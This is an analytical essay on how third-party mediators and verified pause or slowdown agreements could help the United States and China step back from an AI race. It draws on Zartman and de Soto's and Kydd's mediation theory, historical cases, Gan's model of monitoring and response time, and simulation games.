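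Zartman and de Soto describe three roles for a mediator. A communicator carries messages between parties that won't talk to each other. A formulator suggests ideas for a settlement. A manipulator changes the parties' circumstances, for example by arming the side that is losing or threatening to withdraw aid. Small states and private organisations can act as communicators or formulators. Only a powerful state can act as a manipulator, and only if its own government fully supports the effort.

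In 1970 and 1971 Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, passed messages between President Richard Nixon and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, whose governments had no diplomatic relations. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger pretended to fall ill in Pakistan and flew secretly to Beijing. After that the two governments could talk directly and had little need for a messenger.

A mediator can tell a party directly that it is stuck. Zartman and de Soto advise first expressing sympathy for the party's position, then asking how long the party can go on, what its next escalation would achieve and how the other side would respond. Kissinger took a similar approach with the Israeli cabinet under Golda Meir. He told the ministers that he understood why they refused to negotiate with Egypt, then described how the missed opportunity would look years later, once its consequences were clear.

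A comparison with someone else's disaster can also help. While Robert Doussou was trying to persuade Benin's dictator, Mathieu Kérékou, to accept a new constitution, CNN was reporting on Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator who refused to give in to similar protests. The reports are said to have impressed Kérékou deeply.

The indirect method is to have other people make the argument. A mediator can brief friends of the decision-makers, encourage newspaper articles, or ask a party's allies to say that they won't pay for another push. A mediator can also support Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts or former officials of rival states.

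Parties often resist a mediator's attempts to convince them that they are deadlocked, because they want to win or don't want to admit that they have trapped themselves. Zartman and de Soto add that a party may know something that contradicts the mediator's assessment. This problem is serious for frontier AI because Washington and Beijing can each learn more about their own unreleased systems than any third state can. An official can answer almost any outsider by saying that the outsider hasn't seen the best models.

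### Angola and Namibia

In the 1980s South Africa ruled Namibia and fought in neighbouring Angola, where Cuban troops were defending the government. Chester Crocker, the American assistant secretary of state for Africa from 1981 to 1989, wanted Cuba to withdraw from Angola in exchange for South Africa's withdrawal from Namibia. Namibia would become independent under a plan the UN Security Council had approved in 1978.

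From 1981 to 1986, Crocker's team made suggestions without getting an agreement. Zartman and de Soto call this "positioning", which means staying available and keeping ideas in circulation until the parties want them. Crocker also kept telling everyone that his was the only mediation on offer. South Africa tried to go through Zambia instead and found that he was right.

The fighting then changed the parties' minds. In late 1987 South African forces and their Angolan rebel allies stopped a government offensive, but they failed to take the town of Cuito Cuanavale. Cuba sent thousands more soldiers, some of whom advanced towards the Namibian border. In June 1988 Cuban and South African forces clashed near the border at Techipa and Calueque. Zartman quotes Crocker's judgement that these clashes confirmed "a precarious military stalemate". Further escalation by either side would have led to a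 much larger war.

Crocker timed his diplomacy to the battles. In December 1987 he thought conditions were still wrong for talks. Late in January 1988 Cuban officials joined a meeting in Luanda, the Angolan capital, and he sensed that the negotiation was about to change permanently. In early May he brought Angola, Cuba and South Africa together in London for their first face-to-face talks. They signed the final agreements that December, and Namibia became independent in March 1990.

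It is hard to say how much of this Crocker caused. He described a "battle of perceptions", but most of the evidence of a stalemate came from the fighting itself. Moscow was also losing interest in the war and, like the other outside supporters, pressed its clients to negotiate. Critics argue that tying Namibia's independence to the Cuban withdrawal delayed independence for years. Crocker's clearest contribution was to have terms ready, so that the parties could agree within months of recognising the stalemate.

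He was not neutral either, since from 1986 the United States was arming the South African-backed rebels fighting Angola's government. Angola accepted American mediation anyway because it needed American cooperation to get the South Africans out, and South Africa had few other friends. Nobody has that kind of leverage over the United States and China.

### Why a peacemaker's warning may carry no weight

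A mediator who only wants peace has a reason to say "you cannot win" whether or not it is true. Kydd (2003) built a theory of mediation around this problem, and a small example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose a government's rival is equally likely to be strong or weak. Racing is worth 10 to the government against a strong rival and 70 against a weak one, while restraint is worth 35 either way. With no further information, racing is worth 40 on average, so the government races.

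A neutral mediator now warns that the rival is strong. Because this mediator wants to prevent the race, it would have given the same warning about a weak rival, so the government learns nothing from it. Racing is still worth 40 to the government, so it races.

A mediator that shared the government's interests would want it to race against a weak rival, because racing would then be worth 70. The mediator would warn the government only if the rival really was strong. The government can therefore believe the warning, and it holds back because racing against a strong rival is worth 10.

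Most real advisers fall somewhere between these two. What matters is how often they would give the warning if the rival were weak:

| Chance of a warning when the rival is weak | Chance that the rival is strong, given a warning | Racing | Restraint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 40 | 35 | Race |
| 50% | 67% | 30 | 35 | Hold back |
| 0% | 100% | 10 | 35 | Hold back |

The warning works if this chance is below about 71%. So a mediator doesn't have to be perfectly honest, but the government has to believe that the mediator would sometimes say "go ahead".

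The mediator also needs independent information about the rival, because a weak rival would claim to be strong if asked. In Kydd's example, the mediator's information is wrong 40% of the time. An honest mediator with information that accurate would reduce the value of racing here from 40 to 34, which is just enough.

A trusted mediator can also start a race. If restraint were worth 45, the government would hold back without any advice. A mediator it trusted might then report that the rival was weak, and the government would race for the payoff of 70. Kydd finds the same effect in his model, where mediation raises the risk of war if the listener was already inclined to make a large concession. An adviser who wants victory more than the government does is too partisan, and will say that the rival is weak whatever the evidence.

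*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002), an earlier version of the article, compares two attempts at mediation. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, tried to persuade Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. His envoy told General Leopoldo Galtieri so in Spanish, and Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he sympathised with Britain and would have said the same thing even if it were false. In June 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, that NATO was preparing to invade Kosovo. Milošević gave way after this warning from a country that favoured Serbia.

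The comparison is suggestive, but Milošević also learned from Chernomyrdin's visit that Russia would not rescue him. Losing his most powerful backer may have mattered as much as learning about NATO's plans.

By the same logic, NATO gained from a mediator who leaned towards Serbia, because only such a person could convince Milošević that NATO was serious. If American officials ever want Beijing to believe that China can't win the AI race, they should hope the message comes from someone who would like China to win.

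### What later studies found

Kydd's result depends on the mediator having nothing to lose by lying. But a mediator who expects to be asked again has a reputation to protect, and the parties may later discover a lie. In *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, Menninga (2024) reviews this debate and notes that one formal study found circumstances in which impartial mediators can reveal information too.

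Others doubt that bias helps at all. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the outsiders most likely to resolve a dispute are the least likely to volunteer. If so, biased mediators may appear often in the record more because they volunteer than because they succeed. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, takes a middle position, arguing that parties will accept a mediator whose bias is not too strong, and that once accepted, such a mediator can be as effective as an unbiased one.

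Evidence from civil wars favours biased mediators, with qualifications. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson, 2013) reports that between 1989 and 2003, mediators who leaned towards the government were especially good at producing settlements. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009) argues that neutral mediators tend to rush into lower-quality agreements, whereas biased ones insist on terms that protect the side they favour. But much of the explanation depends on one side being a recognised government and the other a weaker rebel group, and neither the United States nor China is in a rebel group's position.

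Neutral mediators can still start talks and bring in others who have more influence. In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the Palestine Liberation Organization and the United States, Israel's main supporter, and so helped the United States become a peacemaker.

Persuading a government that its rival would keep a bargain may also take a different mediator from persuading it that the rival is strong. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that in a single encounter neither a partisan nor somebody who only wants cooperation can persuade one side to trust the other. The mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not stand to lose too much from conflict. A hawk might therefore be able to convince Washington that it can't win, but not that Beijing would honour a deal.

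A team can combine these qualities. Menninga studied civil wars from 1989 to 2005, when nearly half of all mediation efforts had more than one mediator. Teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to get an agreement signed, but only if the team was small.

### Who has tried to mediate on AI

The United Nations has given both powers a place to cooperate without giving up much. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop it, and each country co-sponsored the other's. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Zartman and de Soto point out that UN mediators depend on a mandate from that council, where the United States and China both have a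 veto.

Singapore has done more than most states of its size to bring the two sides together. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers and officials, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The meeting produced the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of priorities for AI safety research. It identifies areas in which rivals would gain by sharing their work, much as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents. It discusses the dangers of AI but doesn't address whether the United States or China can win the race.

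Switzerland has mostly served as a venue. Private meetings took place in Geneva before the official talks of May 2024. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts there in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that usually works on conflicts in the Middle East, arranged these meetings, and the American and Chinese governments knew about them.

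The Gulf states have money, energy and long experience mediating other disputes, but the United Arab Emirates has largely sided with the United States on AI. G42, its leading AI company, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A year later, the Emirates and the United States announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi to run on American chips. No Gulf government has publicly carried messages about AI between Washington and Beijing.

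Middle powers have become less successful at getting the United States and China to endorse joint statements on AI. Britain got both to sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of meetings on military AI. The United States and China both endorsed the statement from the first meeting, in The Hague in February 2023, but China declined to endorse the one from the second, in Seoul in 2024. Reuters reported that neither signed at the third, in Spain in February 2026, and that only 35 of the 85 countries present did.

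Some middle powers do have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and both the United States and China want those machines. But since 2019 the Dutch government has kept them out of China at Washington's urging, which makes it a poor candidate to carry a message about the race to Beijing.

Track II talks have lasted longer than most official ones. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, and its members have worked out shared definitions of technical terms. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought leading Western and Chinese scientists together since October 2023. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines", one of which was that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such meetings let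 people discuss ideas that officials could not raise in public. Participants have concentrated on what would be dangerous, and they have not told either government in a joint statement that it can't win the race.

Individual scientists can sometimes reach top leaders. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua who has taken part in the safety dialogues, received a personal letter from Xi Jinping in June 2024. But many of the scientists who speak out about AI want the race to stop, and governments know it. A researcher who expects human extinction is in the position Zartman and de Soto warn mediators to avoid, feeling more pain from the conflict than the parties do, which lets the parties control the mediator.

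Company leaders have better access, and some know what the unreleased systems can do, but they have a financial interest in what governments decide. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, visited Beijing several times in 2025 and lobbied Trump to allow more chip sales to China. He may have been right about the policy, but he would have given the same advice even if it were wrong, because Nvidia stood to profit from the sales.

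| Candidate | Access to both leaderships | Expertise in AI | Interest | Credibility on whether a side can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Formal, but Washington resists | Through its scientific panel | Agreement, and a role for itself | Weak in Washington |
| Singapore | Good | Good | Good relations with both | Moderate with both |
| Switzerland | Good as a host | Moderate | Hosting | Untested |
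| Gulf states | Good | Growing | American chips | Weak in Beijing |
| Groups of middle powers | At summits | Strong in a few countries | Mixed, and many are American allies | Weak in Beijing |
| Track II talks | Through individuals | Strong | Varies | Depends on who takes part |
| Scientists | A few have it | Very strong | Many want a slowdown | Weak if they would always say the same |
| Company leaders | Very good | Very strong | Commercial | Weak if the advice suits their business |

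A government may find one of its own hawks the most believable messenger. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. By Kydd's reasoning, his warning is more believable than a lifelong campaigner's because he plainly wanted America to win. The warning did not visibly change policy. The paper also recommends strong competition in chips and military AI, so an official could accept it without slowing anything down.

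A hawk with a security clearance could also judge what the unreleased systems can do. Svensson calls such people insiders, and argues that they know more than outsiders about a party's strength and resolve and would risk too much by misleading people they will go on working with. He adds that insiders tend to take on the easiest conflicts, which may explain some of their success.

### Whether direct talks are enough

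The United States and China already have an official dialogue on AI and are setting up a channel for incidents, so they don't need anyone to carry messages. They can also propose terms themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated their main arms treaties without a mediator.

Neither government can credibly tell the other that it cannot win, because each would gain if the other slowed down and so would say this regardless of the facts. The remaining job is smaller than Crocker's, and two sets of people could share it. Advisers whom each government already trusts would judge the race for their own side, and a neutral host such as Singapore would give them a place to compare conclusions. This is close to the balanced team that Menninga recommends for civil wars, though nobody has tested it on two great powers.

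### What to say, and to whom

An adviser has to give Washington and Beijing the same message, for example that a gap of some months will probably persist and will probably not be decisive. The two governments talk to each other, so an adviser who told Washington that China will soon catch up and Beijing that it never will would soon lose the trust of both. The message must also be true. If the November 2026 chip rule produces a long and growing American lead, an honest adviser will have to say so, and Washington will have less reason to stop.

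A mediator can emphasise different parts of the same finding to each government. *Leadership Change and Negotiation Initiatives in Intractable Civil Conflicts* (Lieberfeld, 2016) compares South Africa, Mozambique, Israel and the Palestinians, Northern Ireland and the Indonesian province of Aceh. Governments in these conflicts tended to open talks when their long-term position was worsening but they could credibly claim a recent improvement. F. W. de Klerk's government had suppressed the uprisings of the 1980s and expected its advantage to fade, so it preferred to bargain early. The equivalent message to Washington is that it is ahead now and can win better terms today than it could later. This works only if American officials believe their lead will lose value, and many expect automated research to make it more valuable.

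Beijing would be harder to address. If its leaders think that time is on their side, the same argument tells them to wait.

In each of Lieberfeld's cases, a new leader on the government's side took the initiative, which supports what Stedman found in Rhodesia about changes of leader. De Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, faced much the same pressures and refused to negotiate with the African National Congress. Lieberfeld chose only conflicts that ended in agreement, so his cases can't show how often new leaders carry on as before. But they suggest that a mediator should spend time with possible successors. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and China's Communist Party holds its next congress in 2027, though Xi may well stay on.

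### How mediation goes wrong

Too many mediators can undo one another's work. They give the parties different signals, and each party looks for the mediator who will offer it the best terms. Menninga cites Burundi, where many mediators failed to coordinate and undermined the peace process. A bad handover can do similar damage. When Haig gave up mediating the Falklands dispute, the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, took over, but the United States had sided with Britain and did not tell him where the talks stood.

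There are already many forums for AI. The UN has a dialogue, there are various summits, and in July 2025 China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai. Each power can attend the meetings that suit it and ignore the rest.

A warning can also sound like the rival's propaganda, and sometimes it is. In 1950 the Soviet-backed World Peace Council launched the Stockholm Appeal for a ban on nuclear weapons, and claimed hundreds of millions of signatures. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and its secretary of state, Dean Acheson, called the appeal a propaganda trick. The following year American prosecutors charged the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, who had helped circulate the appeal, with failing to register as a foreign agent. A judge acquitted him, but by then sincere supporters of a ban had learned how easily others could treat them as tools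 of Moscow.

Zartman and de Soto's advice to plant ideas discreetly in newspapers looks risky. If a reporter found that a foreign government or a campaign group had secretly paid for articles saying that America can't win the AI race, officials could dismiss the argument because of who paid for it. Advisers who publish under their own names and disclose who funds them would be easier to believe.

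Pressure can backfire when a party isn't ready to give in, as it did with Iran during the hostage crisis. Zartman sees the same pattern in Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, when holding out against American threats became a kind of victory. He thinks that if there was any chance of negotiating, it came early. A public campaign to make Xi or Trump admit that the race is lost could backfire in the same way, because either could then present staying in the race as a refusal to be bullied.

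Threatening to walk out is the one form of pressure open to almost any mediator. But Zartman and de Soto caution that a mediator who leaves and blames one side will probably not be able to return for a long time. Before the Camp David talks of 2000, President Bill Clinton promised not to blame anyone if they failed, but when they did, he blamed the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat.

When neither persuasion nor pressure works, they advise returning to positioning. In 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave out the White House telephone number and told the Israelis and Palestinians to call when they were serious about peace. Waiting like this does little harm in most conflicts, but it may do more with AI, which changes quickly. Crocker had six years to prepare, and six years before November 2026 one of the most capable language models was GPT-3, which could barely hold a conversation.

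## Offering an alternative to racing, and what to do if it is refused

A government that learns from a trusted adviser that it cannot win the race still has to decide what to do instead. If the only other choice is to let its rival win, it has a strong reason to reject the advice. Zartman and de Soto write that a stalemate without a way out leaves the parties with nowhere to go. They add that parties seldom ask for talks openly, because doing so could sound like surrender.

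People who think that winning would be good for the world are especially hard to persuade. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects some of their statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. Anyone who agrees with them will see restraint as a sacrifice even if the race is dangerous. An alternative therefore has to protect some of what they hoped to gain by winning.

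A proposal can be useful even if the parties reject it at first. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the British diplomat Lord Caradon put the idea of exchanging territory for security into a UN resolution. The Arab states were refusing to negotiate, but the formula helped prepare later negotiations.

Each side also has to believe that the other would keep a bargain. In the earlier example of two evenly matched rivals, racing became the better choice once a side put the chance of the other cheating above one in seven. Weakness makes the problem worse. Zartman and de Soto warn that parties who feel much weaker than their opponents avoid negotiating, and may be unable to keep any agreement they reach. China would probably be behind in AI when it entered an agreement, so it would want some assurance that the terms wouldn't widen the gap.

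### Rules, slowdowns and halts

The most modest alternative is a set of rules on AI incidents and the military use of AI, which Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss. Both countries would give up little by accepting these rules, but some would be much easier to check than others. For example, a country can often tell when a foreign AI agent has broken into its networks, but can hardly tell from outside whether a person approved a drone's target.

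In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships from harassing and colliding with each other. Both crews could see a violation as it happened, and naval officers met every year to discuss complaints. Like the 1963 hotline, the rules didn't end the competition between the two sides, but Zartman and de Soto count cooperation on side issues among the early signs of a way out.

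Slowing development would require more. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could see unreleased models that foreign governments can't see. But they would reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusted them, and it might suspect that Amodei wanted to slow the race while American companies were ahead.

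The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, has a more detailed proposal called Plan A. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States, China and other major powers. Several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors and a former OpenAI researcher, wants companies to reveal everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

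*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the timetable, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

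The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, wants a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how its technical governance team would enforce one:

- Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about four times that.
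- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments would ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The limit on chips fits the limits on training. At half their peak speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a medium-sized run without being monitored, but would need years to complete a banned one.

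The ban on research would be harder to enforce, because a few people can work on a better algorithm with little equipment. Better algorithms would also make a training run of 10²⁴ operations more dangerous each year. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, cost the industry money, expose sensitive information to inspectors and deprive people of useful AI. They still think racing is worse, but they say the halt might have to last for decades and that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

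### Sharing benefits with a rival that holds back

A leader could also pay its rival to stop racing, but both sides might distrust the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and keep racing. If it paid in instalments, the follower would fall behind until it was no longer a threat, and then the leader could stop paying.

*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, proposes sharing technology instead. In their model, research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both countries. Any discovery might be the transformative one that ends the race. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it gives the follower something older, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts its own research, both race from then on.

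The follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and both countries suffer fewer accidents. Because the follower never falls further behind, it can still threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

The bargain depends on the size of the gap. In one worked example, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the follower would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more, the leader would rather race than share, because it will probably win anyway. The range differs in other examples, and when ordinary AI progress is worth less, a large gap can be enough to prevent a race. The model measures gaps in discoveries, so it can't show whether a six-month lead is the right size.

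The follower also has to accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first. This would be hard for Beijing if it thought the winner could dominate it. Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries receive help with civilian nuclear technology if they don't build weapons. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so. But none of the great powers gave up nuclear weapons under the treaty.

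China also has reason to doubt that a leader would keep sharing. In 1959 the Soviet Union went back on its promise to give China a sample atomic bomb, and the next year it recalled its experts. China tested its own bomb in 1964. This history fits the model's prediction that a follower will resume its own work if the sharing stops, but it wouldn't encourage Beijing to stop in the first place.

| Alternative | What governments would do | How they would check | Effect on the American lead |
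|---|---|---|---|
| Limited rules | Report incidents and keep people involved in military decisions | Victims may notice incidents; military promises are hard to check | None |
| Plan A | Slow down, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040 | Declared computing power, chip counts, audited data centres, open research | Stays roughly the same if the pause holds |
| MIRI's halt | Ban large training runs and dangerous research | Chip tracking, inspectors at monitored sites, intelligence agencies | Gradually disappears |
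| Benefit-sharing | The leader shares older technology and the follower stops its own work on the most powerful AI | Watching for large purchases and hiring; ending the deal after a violation | Stays the same until the leader wins |

### How long a state has to respond

A pause is worth little if one country can secretly resume work and overtake the other before anyone reacts. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much time the other country would have to respond.

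He imagines a leader and a follower six months behind that both stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly starts again, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. The delay is longer than the original lead because 81% of the follower's early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. As the gap closes, less is left to copy, and the follower has to rely more on its own research, which is slower.

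This response time gets shorter as the pause continues. In the model, both countries keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. After two years, a secret programme would have 16 times as much computing power as at the start, which Gan assumes would make its research four times as fast. It would catch up in less than six months, even though neither country's declared models had changed.

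The pause can last only while inspections are good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to a pause that both countries keep, 1.0 to racing and 3.2 to cheating successfully. A country that the other catches in time gets 1.0, because the race resumes. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would detect a secret programme, per month, and w the response time in months. The chance that they miss it for the whole of w is e^(−mw).
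2. Cheating has an expected value of 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw). This is no more than 2.5 if mw is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
4. The response time must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response time in months | Detection rate needed | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
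|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the response time falls to 6.89 months. From then on, a pause with enough monitoring would be worth less to each country than racing. But Plan A's pause would last five years.

Negotiators could extend this limit. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last at least 31.8 months. If both countries committed to the same safety research, and inspectors checked it, a pause would be safer and therefore worth more, so it could last 25.5 months even at the original monitoring cost. But if the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, the limit would fall to 10.9 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible.

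A fixed deadline for detecting cheating would become useless. Detecting it within ten months is fast enough at the start of the pause, but a secret programme that began a year later would have caught up by then. The deadline would have to get shorter over time, or the countries would have to agree to restart earlier. They could also limit the number of new chips, since the time available to respond shrinks only because computing power grows. AI companies would object, because they use the same chips to serve customers.

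If companies revealed their research under Plan A, they would find it harder to keep a programme secret, but a follower could copy their methods faster. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads lengthens the initial response time from 12 months to almost 15.

All these dates depend on invented values. Gan says there is no evidence for the figures for how much a country values survival or control. The direction of the effects is more reliable than the dates, but it also depends on several assumptions.

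One assumption is that governments care only about whether cheating pays on average. With the least monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. By Gan's formula, that would cost about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what the pause adds to the value of racing. Defence ministries tend to worry about what a rival could do as well as what it would gain, so many would find Gan's standard too weak.

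Gan also makes cheating look too attractive by assuming that the follower succeeds once it passes the leader's frozen level. But in his own simulation, a leader that waited out the full three years of a planned pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If being first to that level were all that mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

Strong fear of a race can also undermine the agreement. In the AI scenario behind Gan's model, a race has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, and the follower would know it. Inspections therefore can't deter cheating for about the first six months, until safety research has made a race less dangerous.

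### What players did in simulated races

No two governments have ever tried to pause frontier AI, but people have tried it in simulation games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represented the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. They divided their resources between making AI more capable and making it safer, and could negotiate, spy or attack. Facilitators decided whether their actions worked, often by rolling dice.

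Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together in only a few games, and they often broke these agreements. In some games, a facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat.

In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from winning the race. Negotiations near the end usually failed because the players had too little time. The best results came when teams recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict verification. Even then, a dice roll typically decided whether the AI was safe.

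The facilitators came to think a good outcome often requires an agreement guaranteeing that each country can keep its own system of government. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such an agreement protected Western countries. Few of the proposals for slowing down cover such guarantees in much detail. A government that expected to survive its rival's victory would have less reason to race or attack, though it might doubt that a rival with superintelligence would keep its promise.

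This evidence is limited. The conclusions come from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They don't say exactly how many games ended in attacks or broken agreements. The rules gave players reasons to race, and cheating had no real-world consequences for them.

At least 39 games included people who worked in AI or were training to do so, but the groups came mostly from companies, think tanks, courses and student bodies. Few if any players were serving officials. Of the 35 games with a recorded country, none took place in China. The games can help find ways an agreement could fail, but they can't show how often real governments would cheat.

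### If neither government sees a deadlock

Washington and Beijing may reject every alternative because at least one of them still expects to win. A mediator can then wait and stay available, as Crocker did in southern Africa. In El Salvador, the UN secretary-general began offering help in November 1986, three years before the guerrilla offensive that made serious talks possible.

People who want an AI agreement can use such a delay to prepare. Cheaper and less intrusive inspections would make a longer pause possible, and both countries could work on them without agreeing to slow down. But Scher and colleagues warn that verification may become impossible if more countries learn to make advanced chips, or if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

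Another option is to change what each side gains by continuing. Zartman and de Soto advise combining rewards with threats, and helping the weaker side so that neither feels beaten. The United States armed Israel after its early losses to Egypt in the 1973 war. This restored a stalemate, and Israel later withdrew from the Sinai. But a stalemate that outsiders create can last for decades. The United States armed Morocco in Western Sahara in 1976 for a similar reason, and that conflict was still unsettled when Zartman and de Soto wrote about it in 2010.

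For AI, their advice might mean giving China more access to computing power. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has at times loosened its controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips under certain conditions. More equal computing power might convince Washington that it couldn't win the race, but it would make a pause harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, which is too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

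A large American lead isn't ideal either. If the leader expected to get 55% of control in a renewed race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from the pause, and the limit would fall from 18.9 months to 10.8. Washington could make up for this by offering rewards that don't speed up Chinese AI, such as lower tariffs or access to medicines that American models helped to discover.

A shock might change both governments' minds, but nobody can rely on one. The December 2004 tsunami hurt both sides in the civil war in the Indonesian province of Aceh, especially the rebels, and led directly to peace talks. Drought in the Horn of Africa in the mid-1970s had the opposite effect. Refugees from Ethiopia's Ogaden region went to Somalia's capital and urged the government to drive the Ethiopians out.

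An AI disaster could push governments towards limits on AI or towards racing harder. If an American system caused it, Beijing might demand limits, or conclude that it needed stronger AI to defend itself. If a Chinese system caused it, many in Washington would call for tighter chip controls. Governments would be more likely to choose limits if they already had draft terms and some way of investigating the disaster together.

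### When pressure leads to attack, and when restraint is a mistake

A government under pressure may attack instead of giving up. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which soon cut off most of Japan's oil. Japanese leaders expected their reserves to last about two years at most and decided to go to war while their navy still had fuel.

Chip controls don't create such a clear deadline, because China makes some chips itself and its armed forces can operate without the newest ones. The controls would be more dangerous if Beijing thought it was losing its last chance to catch up and that the Americans were close to a decisive lead. Players of Intelligence Rising attacked in a similar situation.

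The opposite mistake would be to believe in a deadlock that doesn't exist. Suppose racing is worth 60 to the United States if it can win and 10 if the race is deadlocked, while an agreement is worth 35 either way. The United States should then accept the agreement only if it thinks a deadlock is more than 50% likely. An official who thinks the United States can probably win would be right to refuse, even if critics say the official is failing to face facts.

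The choice changes if the United States can leave the agreement with most of its lead intact. Suppose such an agreement would be worth 50 if the United States could have won the race. It should then accept if it thinks a deadlock is more than about 29% likely. Keeping that option open favours short pauses with regular reviews over a halt lasting decades. It also makes response time more important, because a leader that discovered cheating too late would have no lead to return to.

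China would see the same terms differently, because a pause that freezes the gap would keep it in second place, and the review would let the United States restart with its lead intact. China might accept this if it expected to fall further behind otherwise, or if it received enough in return.

The United States could also slow down alone, but not for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while Gan's model puts it at 12. In his simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with continued safety research, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a mutual pause of the same length.

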